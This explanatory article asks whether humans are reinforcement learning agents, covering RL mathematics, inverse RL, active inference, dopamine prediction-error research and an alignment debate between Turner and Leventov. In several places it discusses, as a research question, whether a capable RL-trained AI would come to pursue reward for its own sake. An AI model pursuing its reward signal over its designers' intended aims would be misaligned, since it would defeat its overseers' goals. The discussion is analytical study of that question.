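# Whether humans are reinforcement learning agents

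## Reinforcement learning and the dispute over applying it to people

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns which actions to take from numerical scores for their results. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, and companies now use RL to train large language models on hard problems. The method grew out of psychologists' experiments on cats, rats and pigeons. Neuroscientists later used its mathematics to describe how brains learn.

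Much of the recent argument over whether people are RL agents comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. Alignment researchers want to know what a very capable system will care about after training on reward. Humans are an appealing test case because they are intelligent, plainly learn from reward at least some of the time, and can be studied now, but some researchers think it is a mistake to use them this way.

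### How an RL system learns

A reinforcement learning problem has an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent observes its situation and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new situation. For example, a robot might collect empty cans in an office. Its situation includes its position and battery level, and its actions include searching another room and returning to the charger. A designer might set a reward of +1 for each can and −20 for a flat battery. The rule that sets these rewards is called the reward function. The rule or mechanism that chooses an action based on the situation is called the policy, and it can be anything from a lookup table to a long calculation.

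A reward grades only the action the agent took, whereas in supervised learning, the other common way to train a system, each training example comes with the right answer. When a robot earns +1 in the kitchen, the reward doesn't show whether the corridor would have been better. The robot has to explore to find out, and while exploring it misses cans it could have collected by sticking to what already works. The effects of a decision can also be delayed. If the battery dies at four o'clock, the bad decision may have come at two. Working out which earlier steps deserve the credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

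Because of such delays, an agent that looked only at the next reward would do badly. What matters is value, the total future reward it can expect from a situation or action. Most RL methods count later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on, the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the total. Reward and value can differ, as the charger shows. The robot earns no reward for visiting it, because there are no cans there, but the visit has a high value because a charged robot can go on to collect many. Both quantities are numbers, not feelings. A system can learn from reward without enjoying anything, though people often compare reward to pleasure.

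### Learning from prediction errors

The agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. One widely used method, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate by the gap between what the agent expected and what it found. Write s for the present situation, s′ for the next one, r for the reward received on the way, and V for the agent's current estimate of value. The gap, or reward prediction error, is

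δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the correction is

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The term r + γV(s′) is a second estimate of the value of s, made one step later with a little more information. The agent moves its old estimate towards the new one by a fraction α, the learning rate, which is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rat hears a sound and a moment later gets a food pellet. The pellet is a reward of 1, α is 0.3, and the value of the sound starts at 0. The trial ends with the food, so V(s′) is 0 and the error is 1 minus the current value of the sound.

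| Trial | Value of the sound before | Prediction error δ | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 0.960 | 0.040 | 0.972 |

Each trial closes three tenths of the remaining gap, so the value after n trials is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. The pellet is worth 1 on every trial, but the error shrinks, so learning slows. If the experimenter withholds the pellet on trial 11, the error is −0.972 and the value of the sound drops to 0.680.

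The term γV(s′) had no effect in that example. It matters if, after trial 10, the experimenter switches on a light just before the sound. No food arrives between the light and the sound, so r is 0 for that step, but the sound already has a value of 0.972. With γ = 0.9, the error at the light is about 0.875, and the light's value after its first trial is 0.262. Value has passed from the sound back to the light, even though no reward immediately followed the light. Over many trials, a long chain of events can acquire value in this way, which is how the method handles delayed reward.

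### Values, policies and models

The simplest way for an agent to act on learned values is to estimate a value for each action in each situation and usually take the action with the highest estimate, occasionally choosing at random to explore.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead. Imagine an agent with two levers, which pulls each of them half the time. It pulls the left one and receives a reward of 1. The algorithm then changes the agent's adjustable numbers, θ, in the direction that makes a left pull more probable, and the size of the change depends on the reward:

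θ ← θ + αr∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Suppose there is one adjustable number per lever, the usual "softmax" rule turns those numbers into probabilities, and α = 0.4. One rewarded pull of the left lever then raises the probability of choosing left from 0.50 to about 0.60. The agent has stored no estimate of what the lever is worth. Its policy need not represent reward either, since reward only multiplies the change in θ. Many systems combine the two approaches by having one component learn values and using its prediction errors to train a separate policy.

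The methods described so far are model-free, since they build up values or habits from past reward and never predict what an action will lead to. A model-based agent learns how its surroundings work and chooses by predicting the results of its actions. Suppose a commuter who has driven over the same bridge for years hears on the radio that it has closed. A purely model-free learner would drive to the bridge anyway, lose an hour, and slightly lower the value it assigns to that route. It might take several such mornings before it valued another route more highly. A commuter with a mental map would take a tunnel instead that same day. This kind of planning takes more computation, and its results depend on how accurate the map is. A single agent can use both methods, and a model-based agent can still learn values from reward.

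### From puzzle boxes to language models

In the late 1890s Edward Thorndike watched cats escape from puzzle boxes. The experiments led to his Law of Effect, formulated early in the next century, which holds that animals repeat actions that lead to pleasant outcomes and drop those that lead to unpleasant ones. B. F. Skinner based his psychology on a similar principle and used food to train pigeons, step by step, to peck out tunes on a four-key piano. The idea of prediction errors came later, partly from the work of Leon Kamin. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, although it was just as close in time to the outcome, because the first cue already led them to expect the outcome. Robert Rescorla and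 Allan Wagner put this into an equation in the 1970s, and in the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it from whole trials to moment-by-moment prediction. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the firing of many dopamine neurons in monkeys largely matches the prediction error, δ. Engineers meanwhile applied reinforcement learning on a larger scale. *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair, 2025) traces the history from Skinner's laboratory to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that taught itself Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and then to the "reasoning" language models of OpenAI and DeepSeek.

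Given this ancestry, RL naturally resembles some animal learning. Sutton told Crair that he had been "mining the psychological literature for animals", and that RL is basically instrumental learning, the psychologists' name for learning from the consequences of one's actions. The dispute over how far this resemblance extends to people began long before anyone worried about AI. Skinner thought that children acquire even language through reinforcement. Noam Chomsky attacked the claim in a famous review, and psychologists began to turn from reinforcement to the innate abilities of the human mind.

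### Turner's claim and Leventov's objection

The version of the dispute that concerns AI began with an essay by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who wrote his doctorate on RL theory. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued against the common expectation that a very capable system trained by RL will end up pursuing reward for its own sake. He proposed that reward instead strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led up to it, and that these are mostly about things other than reward.

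Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment picks out the thoughts that brought the person there: the shop is nearby, it will be fun to see everyone, this slice is mine and I'm hungry. Those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. None of them is about reward, so on Turner's account the person does not come to want reward itself more. If the person had sat down thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the strengthened thoughts would include thoughts about reward. Turner also argues from the fact that people do not cross the world to take cocaine, and he states the assumption behind these examples: "humans are probably RL agents in the appropriate ways".

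Roman Leventov, an independent researcher who writes on intelligence and agency, rejected that assumption in a comment under the essay. He defined an RL agent as one with a particular class of architecture suited to a specific kind of training. He argued that humans do not fit this definition at the level of biology, because neurons and synapses "don't represent a policy", or at the level of thinking. He concluded that human examples could mislead and that nobody should analyse people as RL agents.

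The dispute matters because Turner uses people as evidence for two opposing conclusions. Most people do not try to stimulate their own reward circuitry directly. Turner's explanation is that they have learned to care about things such as dogs and can foresee that they would stop caring about them. If people are RL agents, they are evidence that training on reward can produce a mind with other goals. But Turner also concedes that some people value reward strongly and that many seem to value it weakly. He calls this the strongest evidence he knows of that an artificial agent might come to value reward for its own sake. Leventov's objection, if it holds, removes both pieces of evidence. It does not affect Turner's argument from how the algorithms work, because reward in the lever example above only multiplied a change to the policy, regardless of how human minds work.

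Leventov also expects that sufficiently intelligent systems built by RL will come to behave, at the level of thinking, like the agents of active inference, a theory on which agents act to make their own expectations come true. He also prefers this theory as a description of people. This complicates his position, because if he is right about RL systems, advanced ones would be like people in the respect that matters for predicting what they will do, and human examples might be informative after all.

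Even if people are RL agents, they could be the wrong kind to support the argument. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. People plainly plan, as the commuter does, and someone who avoids cocaine because they foresee addiction is using a model of the world. Turner had written in the original essay that he had also considered a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons carried over, though he expected the design to affect which values an agent acquires.

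Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a more moderate doubt in the discussion under the essay. He thought the comparison was weak evidence because so much besides learning from reward goes on in a human brain. He gave the fear of death and the desire for one's children to succeed as motives that learning from reward does not seem to explain well. He saw little support for the theory that RL produces all human preferences. The theory that RL works alongside other processes seemed more solid to him, but too weak to support Turner's inference.

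Steve Byrnes, whose account of the brain treats learning within a lifetime as model-based RL, replied to a similar remark by asking what a "pure" RL agent would be. The program for an artificial RL agent also contains much besides the reward-driven part, such as settings that the programmer chose in advance and a component that learns to predict incoming data. Byrnes grants that the genome specifies some human circuitry in detail. He believes this includes the circuits that regulate heart rate, since a baby that had to learn to control its heartbeat by trial and error would die.

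## What the claim means: behaviour, algorithm or brain

Turner assumes that humans are RL agents in the ways that matter for his argument, and Leventov denies that they are RL agents at all. The claim they disagree about can mean at least three things. As a claim about behaviour, it means that people's actions maximise some reward function. As a claim about the mind's algorithm, it means that people learn and choose by updating values or a policy from reward. As a claim about the brain, it means that particular cells and synapses carry out that updating, and that something measurable in the tissue serves as the reward.

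The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar division for theories of the brain in general. *Computational Psychiatry*, a paper on mathematical approaches to mental illness, explains his three levels. The "computational" level describes the problem the brain solves, the "algorithmic" level describes the method, and the "implementational" level describes how neurons carry out the method. The levels constrain one another a little. For instance, some calculations are too laborious for neurons, so the brain has to approximate them.

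Still, one of the three claims can be true while another is false. A thermostat set to 20 °C behaves as if it were maximising a reward that falls as the room temperature moves away from 20 °C, but it learns nothing. A robot in its first hour of RL training runs a complete RL algorithm, but it drives into walls and is far from maximising its reward. A person can work through the temporal-difference updates for the rat and its food pellet with pencil and paper, and the same algorithm can run on a chip or in nerve tissue.

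Leventov defines an RL agent by its architecture and training, so his objection concerns the algorithm and the brain. His remark that neurons and synapses do not represent a policy is weak as it stands, because no single connection in an artificial network represents one either. The policy is the whole network's mapping from situations to actions, and a brain also turns situations into actions. His objection would be stronger if nothing in the brain adjusted that mapping as an RL rule does, but only experiments can settle whether anything does.

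### Almost any behaviour maximises some reward

The claim about behaviour is the easiest to defend, because it rules out almost nothing. If a reward function gives 0 for every action in every situation, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including whatever people actually do. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the problem of working out rewards from behaviour, uses this case to show that some solutions are silly. A slightly less silly solution gives 1 for whatever a person actually does and 0 for anything else. Under that reward function, even someone who burns their wages every Friday is maximising reward.

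Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the general problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. They worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and found that the set is typically large, a problem they called degeneracy. To choose among the candidates, they suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. This gives a usable answer, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the researcher and nothing in the behaviour supports it.

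In *Humans aren't agents*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, one speaker concludes that people do want things, but that a modeller can describe them as wanting different things depending on the environment and on how detailed the model is.

The claim about behaviour becomes testable once someone restricts the reward function in advance. For example, "people maximise their lifetime income" is false of anyone who retires early by choice. A researcher could also test a reward function built from food, warmth and company by fixing its weights using one month's behaviour and then trying to predict the next month's. The claim that people maximise some reward or other is compatible with any behaviour, so it gives no reason to expect people to resemble an artificial system trained by RL.

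### Separating goals from errors

Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal, but people forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, so any pair for which p(R) = π fits the observations.

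Suppose that Maria can have crisps or soup for lunch, and every day she takes the crisps. Here are four pairs that fit.

| Reward for crisps | Reward for soup | How Maria chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes the option with the higher reward |
| 0 | 1 | She tries to take the option with the higher reward, but salty food tempts her away from it |
| 0 | 1 | She takes the option with the lower reward |
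| 0 | 0 | She takes crisps whatever the rewards are |

The last two rows are absurd as descriptions of a person, but the first two are not. Friends who watched Maria eat might well disagree about whether she likes crisps or lacks willpower. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the table by showing that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces that policy for every reward function meets the condition.

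Watching Maria in more situations would help if she were known to choose optimally. An observer could raise the price of crisps, or offer her a lottery between the two lunches, and so narrow down what she wants. But the third row of the table survives any such experiment. It reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R), from which it follows that

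(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

in every environment. An observer who knew everything Maria would ever do, including everything she would ever say about her own tastes, could not rule out the reversed pair on that evidence alone.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, does not identify what Maria wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits Maria gives her policy in one short step, so her policy cannot be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A few extra lines of code turn her policy into an absurd pair, such as "no wants at all, and a planner that always does this", so the absurd pairs are among the simplest available. Reversing the sensible pair takes only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's wants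 from their exact opposite either.

The sensible pair is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify every bias in detail, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people were willing to pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include the size of the effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any chosen pair a one-letter name.

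People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observing behaviour. They call them normative assumptions. Psychologists make one whenever they pay volunteers for correct choices and assume the volunteers want the money. With that assumption, researchers can use the choices to help work out which of several specified learning rules a person is using. Without it, the same choices could come from someone who is bad at pursuing money or someone who is successfully pursuing another goal.

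### Goals that a reward cannot express

A reward function cannot capture every goal, even if every policy is optimal for some reward function. A goal usually divides many possible behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones, or ranks them, and a reward function has to reproduce the whole division or ranking. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express certain goals. A Markov reward depends only on the present step (the situation, the action and perhaps the situation that follows).

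One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the goal is to take a different action in each. Put in terms of drinks, the goal is variety: someone has one drink in the morning and one in the afternoon, each time tea or coffee, and wants the two to differ. Let m be the reward for a morning drink and a the reward for an afternoon drink, with the subscripts T for tea and C for coffee. The four possible days are worth:

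- tea then coffee: m_T + γa_C
- coffee then tea: m_C + γa_T
- tea twice: m_T + γa_T
- coffee twice: m_C + γa_C

The two varied days add up to the same total as the two repetitive days, because each sum contains all four rewards once. Suppose both varied days have the highest value, V. The repetitive days must then also add up to 2V, and since neither can exceed V, each equals V. So any rewards that make both varied days optimal make the repetitive days optimal too.

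Abel and colleagues give a second example, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do, and a situation consists only of the agent's position. To check how common the problem is, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many kinds of small environment, most with four situations and three actions. They then ran an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists. In nearly every kind of environment, it found one for only some of the sets.

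The drinks problem disappears if the description of the afternoon includes what the person drank that morning, because the reward can then be 1 for an afternoon drink that differs from the morning one. Since people remember what they drank at breakfast, the example shows that the claim about behaviour depends on what a "situation" includes, not that reward cannot express human goals. Reward cannot express a simple wish for variety if situations are defined narrowly, but if each situation includes the person's whole past, reward can fit almost any behaviour and the claim again rules out very little.

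### When a goal is equivalent to a reward

Sutton, a founder of modern RL, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals this is true of. They treat a goal as preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that give different histories with different probabilities.

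The first four of their five conditions are those John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for rational choice in the 1940s. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C. Continuity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B.

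When these four conditions hold, every history has a utility u, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The change in utility at each step can then count as a reward in a loose sense, though it may depend on everything that happened before.

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Put the same step t in front of two possible futures, A and B. The strength of the person's preference between the futures may then shrink by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1, but it may not change in any other way. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the present step, such that

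u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h. The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, which is how RL calculates a discounted total. The wish for varied drinks breaks the fifth condition because the person prefers coffee after tea and tea after coffee, and a discount can shrink a preference but not reverse it.

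Some ordinary human goals violate the earlier conditions. Suppose a nurse wants to earn as much as she can from an extra shift but will accept at most a 10% chance of missing her daughter's bedtime. Shift A pays £100 and always ends in time. Shift B pays £200 but has a 15% chance of running late, so she prefers A. The hospital then announces that it will toss a coin and cancel whichever shift she chooses if it lands tails. This halves B's chance of a missed bedtime to 7.5%, which is within her limit, and B's expected pay is £100 against £50 for A. She now prefers B, although independence requires that the coin toss not change her preference. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one quantity subject to a limit on another can also violate continuity. Completeness may fail too, if a person has no settled way to compare values such as justice and mercy.

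Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others found that people's choices depart systematically from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person might have perfectly consistent goals but pursue them badly. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it has the same problem as the example of Maria's lunch. When someone's choices break one of the theorem's conditions, we cannot tell from the choices alone whether the inconsistency is in the goal or in how the person pursues it.

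The theorem also does not cover learning. An animal could have preferences that meet all five conditions and satisfy them entirely by instinct, without learning from reward.

### Active inference and its formula

Leventov would instead describe people using active inference, a neuroscience theory closely associated with Karl Friston. An active inference agent has a model of the world that gives probabilities for how its actions change the state of the world and for what it will observe in each state. It perceives by inferring which state probably caused its observations. The theory explains purposeful action by treating the agent's preferences as prior beliefs in the model, which give high probability to the states the agent prefers. On this account, a person who likes to be warm starts out expecting to be warm, and puts on a coat to make the expectation come true.

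The agent compares possible actions by their expected free energy, G, and prefers the lowest. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write it as a sum of two terms. For a single action a, the formula is

G(a) = D[Q(s|a) ‖ C(s)] + E[H(P(o|s))]

The first term is called risk. Q(s|a) is the probability the agent gives to ending up in state s if it takes action a, and C(s) is a prior probability that is higher the more the agent prefers s. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted distribution is from the preferred one. It is the sum over all states of Q(s|a) ln[Q(s|a)/C(s)], and it is zero when the two distributions match.

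The second term is called ambiguity. P(o|s) is the probability of observing o in state s, and H is the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how uncertain the observation would be. H is zero if the state allows only one observation, and ln 2 if it allows exactly two, both equally likely. E is the average over the states the agent predicts.

A hiker can camp in either of two valleys and will certainly reach the one she chooses. Her prior preference is 0.6 for the west valley and 0.4 for the east. The west valley is foggy, and she would be equally likely to see either of two landmarks there. The east valley is clear, and she could see only one thing there. Because she is certain to arrive, the risk of each choice is −ln C, where C is her prior preference for that valley.

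| Valley | Prior C | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| East | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |

She camps in the east, even though she prefers the west, because the fog would leave her observations uncertain.

The risk term can also produce choices that look strange in terms of reward. Suppose an agent's prior gives 0.9 to having dinner and 0.1 to going without, and there is no ambiguity. A guaranteed dinner has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. A 90% chance of dinner matches the prior exactly and has a risk of zero, so the agent chooses the gamble over the guaranteed dinner. Minimising risk favours a spread of possible futures as well as good ones, which active inference researchers sometimes describe as keeping one's options open.

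### Translating active inference into reward

The two theories can be brought together by building the prior out of a reward function R:

C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s))

The number β sets how strongly the prior favours rewarding states. If the west valley has a reward of 1 and the east valley a reward of 0, the hiker's prior of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 0.41. The west has an advantage of β in risk and a disadvantage of 0.693 in ambiguity, so she goes west when β exceeds 0.693. The dinner gamble also becomes less attractive as β grows, because once the prior for dinner is close to 1, even a 10% chance of going without is a serious mismatch.

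Da Costa and colleagues proved the general result that, as β increases without limit, the plans that minimise expected free energy also maximise expected reward, and the other considerations only break ties. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the world and infers the present state exactly.

Whether the agent maximises reward also depends on how it plans. The standard version of active inference is guaranteed to choose the reward-maximising action only when it looks one step ahead. When it looks further ahead, it adds up the scores of all possible later courses of action, including ones the agent would abandon once it saw how events turned out. A newer version, sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will also choose well at each later step. Under the same conditions, it maximises reward over any finite number of steps, using the textbook method of working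 backwards from the last decision to the first.

These results concern how an agent chooses when it already knows its world and its rewards. Da Costa and colleagues point out that when either is unknown, the agent faces a reinforcement learning problem. An active inference agent can handle this by revising its model as data come in, but the proofs do not show that it would revise the model the way an RL system updates its values.

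*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares active inference with control as inference, a branch of RL that treats choosing as a kind of reasoning from evidence. In control as inference, the agent supposes that it will act optimally and infers which actions that would involve. Researchers set the probability that a step counts as optimal proportional to exp(r), where r is the step's reward, so the logarithm of the probability equals the reward plus a constant. Active inference puts the agent's preferences into its beliefs about what it will observe, while control as inference adds them as a separate variable and leaves the agent's model of the world unbiased. Millidge and colleagues constructed a variant of active inference that also encodes preferences as a separate variable, and found that it has exactly the same objective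 as control as inference in problems where the agent can see the full state of the world.

The ordinary form of active inference keeps one important difference, which is easier to see when the preferences apply to observations. Millidge and colleagues then split the score into two parts:

G = −E[ln C(o)] − E[D(Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s))]

The first part is lower when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second part is lower when the agent expects to gain more information, meaning that an observation would move its beliefs further from Q(s), held before the observation, to Q(s|o), held after it. If a hiker thinks a hut is equally likely to be to the left or right, reading a signpost that settles the matter gives an information gain of ln 2.

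A reward-maximising hiker who wanted to reach the hut and planned well would also read the signpost, since it would help her get there. The theories differ when she is on her way home and has no use for the hut. The information then has no value to her if she is maximising an ordinary reward, but it still counts in the active inference score. RL designers can imitate this by adding a bonus for information, as some exploration methods do. Such a bonus depends on the agent's beliefs, whereas an ordinary reward depends on its situation and action. Whether the result still counts as reward maximisation again depends on how much a "situation" may include.

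Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore, sometimes at random and sometimes to learn, and that they like to keep their options open. They conclude that humans are "not purely reward-maximising agents". But they also note that exploring usually brings in more reward over time, which limits what this evidence can show. A diner who tries a new restaurant, for example, may be looking for a better regular one. Stronger evidence would be people giving up something they value for information they could never use.

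### What the translation leaves of Leventov's objection

The objection is much weaker as a claim about behaviour. Rewards can be converted into priors and vice versa, and under the conditions above both theories lead to the same choices. Active inference is also as easy to fit to behaviour after the fact as reinforcement learning is. A theorist can account for Maria's lunches by giving her a strong prior belief that she is someone who eats crisps, but this explains no more than a reward for eating crisps does.

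More of the objection holds at the level of the algorithm. Every active inference agent has a model of the world, so the theory has no direct counterpart to a purely model-free learner that repeats whatever has been rewarded. The theory also predicts that wants and expectations share one representation, while control as inference and most engineering keep them separate. Experiments could in principle test these differences. Active inference researchers also make claims about the brain. *Writing Increases Precision-Weighted Inference of Conceptual Organization*, a paper on why people reason more analytically in writing than in speech, covers each of Marr's levels in turn: a problem of inference, a procedure for updating beliefs, and a proposal for how prediction-error signals and adjustable synapses might carry it out. So researchers who switch to active inference still have to test the same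 three claims separately.

The objection is also partly irrelevant to Turner's argument, which relies on a premise about how people learn from reward rather than whether they maximise it. Evidence that people maximise reward poorly, or seek information for its own sake, does not refute that premise. Leventov himself accepts that "rewarding" neurotransmitters regulate learning and belief updating in humans. If they do, the brain has at least one component that resembles what Turner describes, whichever theory's terms we use for it. How closely that component follows an RL rule, and how much of human motivation it produces, are still open questions.

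### Mixed systems and the meaning of "pure"

Christiano accepts that people learn from reward but denies that they are "purely" RL agents. Byrnes asks what "pure" would mean, since an artificial RL agent's program also combines RL with other components.

Byrnes is right that counting components can't settle whether something is an RL agent. An artificial agent could devote most of its code and nearly all of its computing time to prediction and still get its goals from reward. But Christiano's complaint was about influence. He thinks the non-RL processes in a human brain have a massive effect on what a person ends up pursuing, which need not be true of every agent with a lot of non-RL machinery.

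Two imaginary robots show the difference. The first is the can-collecting robot with a large predictive model added. If its designer changes only the reward, from cans to bottles, and retrains it, it will learn to collect bottles. The second robot has the same code plus a module that copies the goals of whoever it spends time with. Two copies of it with identical reward functions could end up pursuing quite different goals because they spent time with different people. Both designs contain RL, and both are "impure" in the sense that Byrnes finds unhelpful, but the reward function predicts the first robot's goals much better than the second's.

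Byrnes thinks the human reward function has an outsized influence on people's goals but is not the only thing that matters, and he does not claim that humans are entirely like the first robot. He calls his account of the brain a conjecture.

The robots also suggest a test that does not depend on the word "pure". The first half is to change only the reward signal and see whether later behaviour changes as an RL rule predicts. The second half is to keep the reward the same, change something else, such as what the person has watched or been told, and see whether behaviour or goals still change. The test applies to each part of an RL agent separately, and the results may differ between parts. A baby's heartbeat fails the first half, because no reward taught the heart to beat. A liking for a café where someone once ate well might pass both halves, if a friend's recommendation could have produced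 the same liking.

Intervening in this way also avoids part of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Someone who only watches Maria cannot tell her wants from their opposites, but an experimenter who turns up a signal in her brain whenever she picks soup knows which way the signal moved. If she picks soup more often as a result, the signal works as a positive reward in her learning, though this does not show whether she really wants soup.

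## The reward signal in the brain

An RL system needs a reward, and most of the methods described earlier also need a prediction error. The best candidate for the error signal in animals is dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others. The relevant dopamine cells are in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres release dopamine in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that helps select actions.

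By the 1990s researchers had reasons to connect dopamine cells with reward. Rats would press a bar to stimulate their dopamine pathways through an implanted electrode, often choosing this over food. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learned more slowly to press a bar for a food pellet. Neither result showed what the cells signal from one moment to the next.

### Recordings from monkeys

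*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from single dopamine cells in alert monkeys with the temporal-difference algorithm. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the cells fired at the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. That moment came more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the time.

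These results match the prediction error δ. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the error at the juice before training is 1 − 0 = 1, because the monkey expects nothing. After training, the light has a value of 1. The monkey can't predict the light, so its expectation rises from 0 to 1 when the light appears, and the error is 1. The juice then arrives as expected, so the error is 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1. Cells that only registered juice would have kept responding to it after training, and cells that registered the expectation of juice would have stayed active between the light and the juice.

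The cells were also sensitive to timing. Once a monkey had learned when to expect the juice, delivering it half a second early or late made the cells respond to it again. Their firing dipped at the usual time only if the juice was late, since juice that came early had already arrived by then.

Between 55% and 80% of the recorded dopamine cells behaved in these ways. They responded alike to juice and to a piece of apple, but a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not cause the same burst. So the signal seemed to reflect how much better or worse things had turned out than expected, but not which reward had arrived. Because the signal is an error rather than the reward itself, something else in the brain has to register that juice is good for a thirsty monkey. Schultz and colleagues assumed in their model that this information reaches the dopamine cells.

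### Switching the cells on

The recordings show that the firing resembles an error, but not that animals learn from it. To test whether they do, researchers use optogenetics. They add a gene that makes chosen cells sensitive to light, then switch those cells on or off with light from an optical fibre.

Dudhabhate and Costa single out a 2013 experiment in which Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used Kamin's blocking design. Rats normally learn nothing about the second cue in this design, but they did learn about it when the researchers activated the rats' dopamine cells as the reward arrived, creating an artificial prediction error. Other researchers later found that briefly silencing dopamine cells mimicked a negative prediction error.

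Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, used no natural reward. Their mice smelled one of two odours on each trial. On 75% of the trials with the first odour, light then stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. No stimulation followed the second odour. Over time, dopamine release in the five mice began to rise at the first odour and dip when the expected stimulation did not come. The stimulation had less effect when the odour preceded it. The mice also made more anticipatory facial movements after the first odour.

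The learned responses were small, at about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that weak stimulation on only one side of the brain may not have been enough, or that a natural reward supplies something else that the stimulation did not. Still, the two experiments pass the first half of the test proposed in the previous section, because the researchers changed only the signal, and what the animals learned changed in the direction an RL rule predicts.

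### A circuit that performs the subtraction

To produce a temporal-difference error, a brain has to compare the value of the present moment with the value of the moment before. Campbell and colleagues looked for where this happens, focusing on striatal cells that carry the D1 type of dopamine receptor. During the odour training, these "D1 cells" had come to respond more strongly to the first odour, and they did not respond to the dopamine stimulation itself. Their activity therefore behaved like V, the value in the formula.

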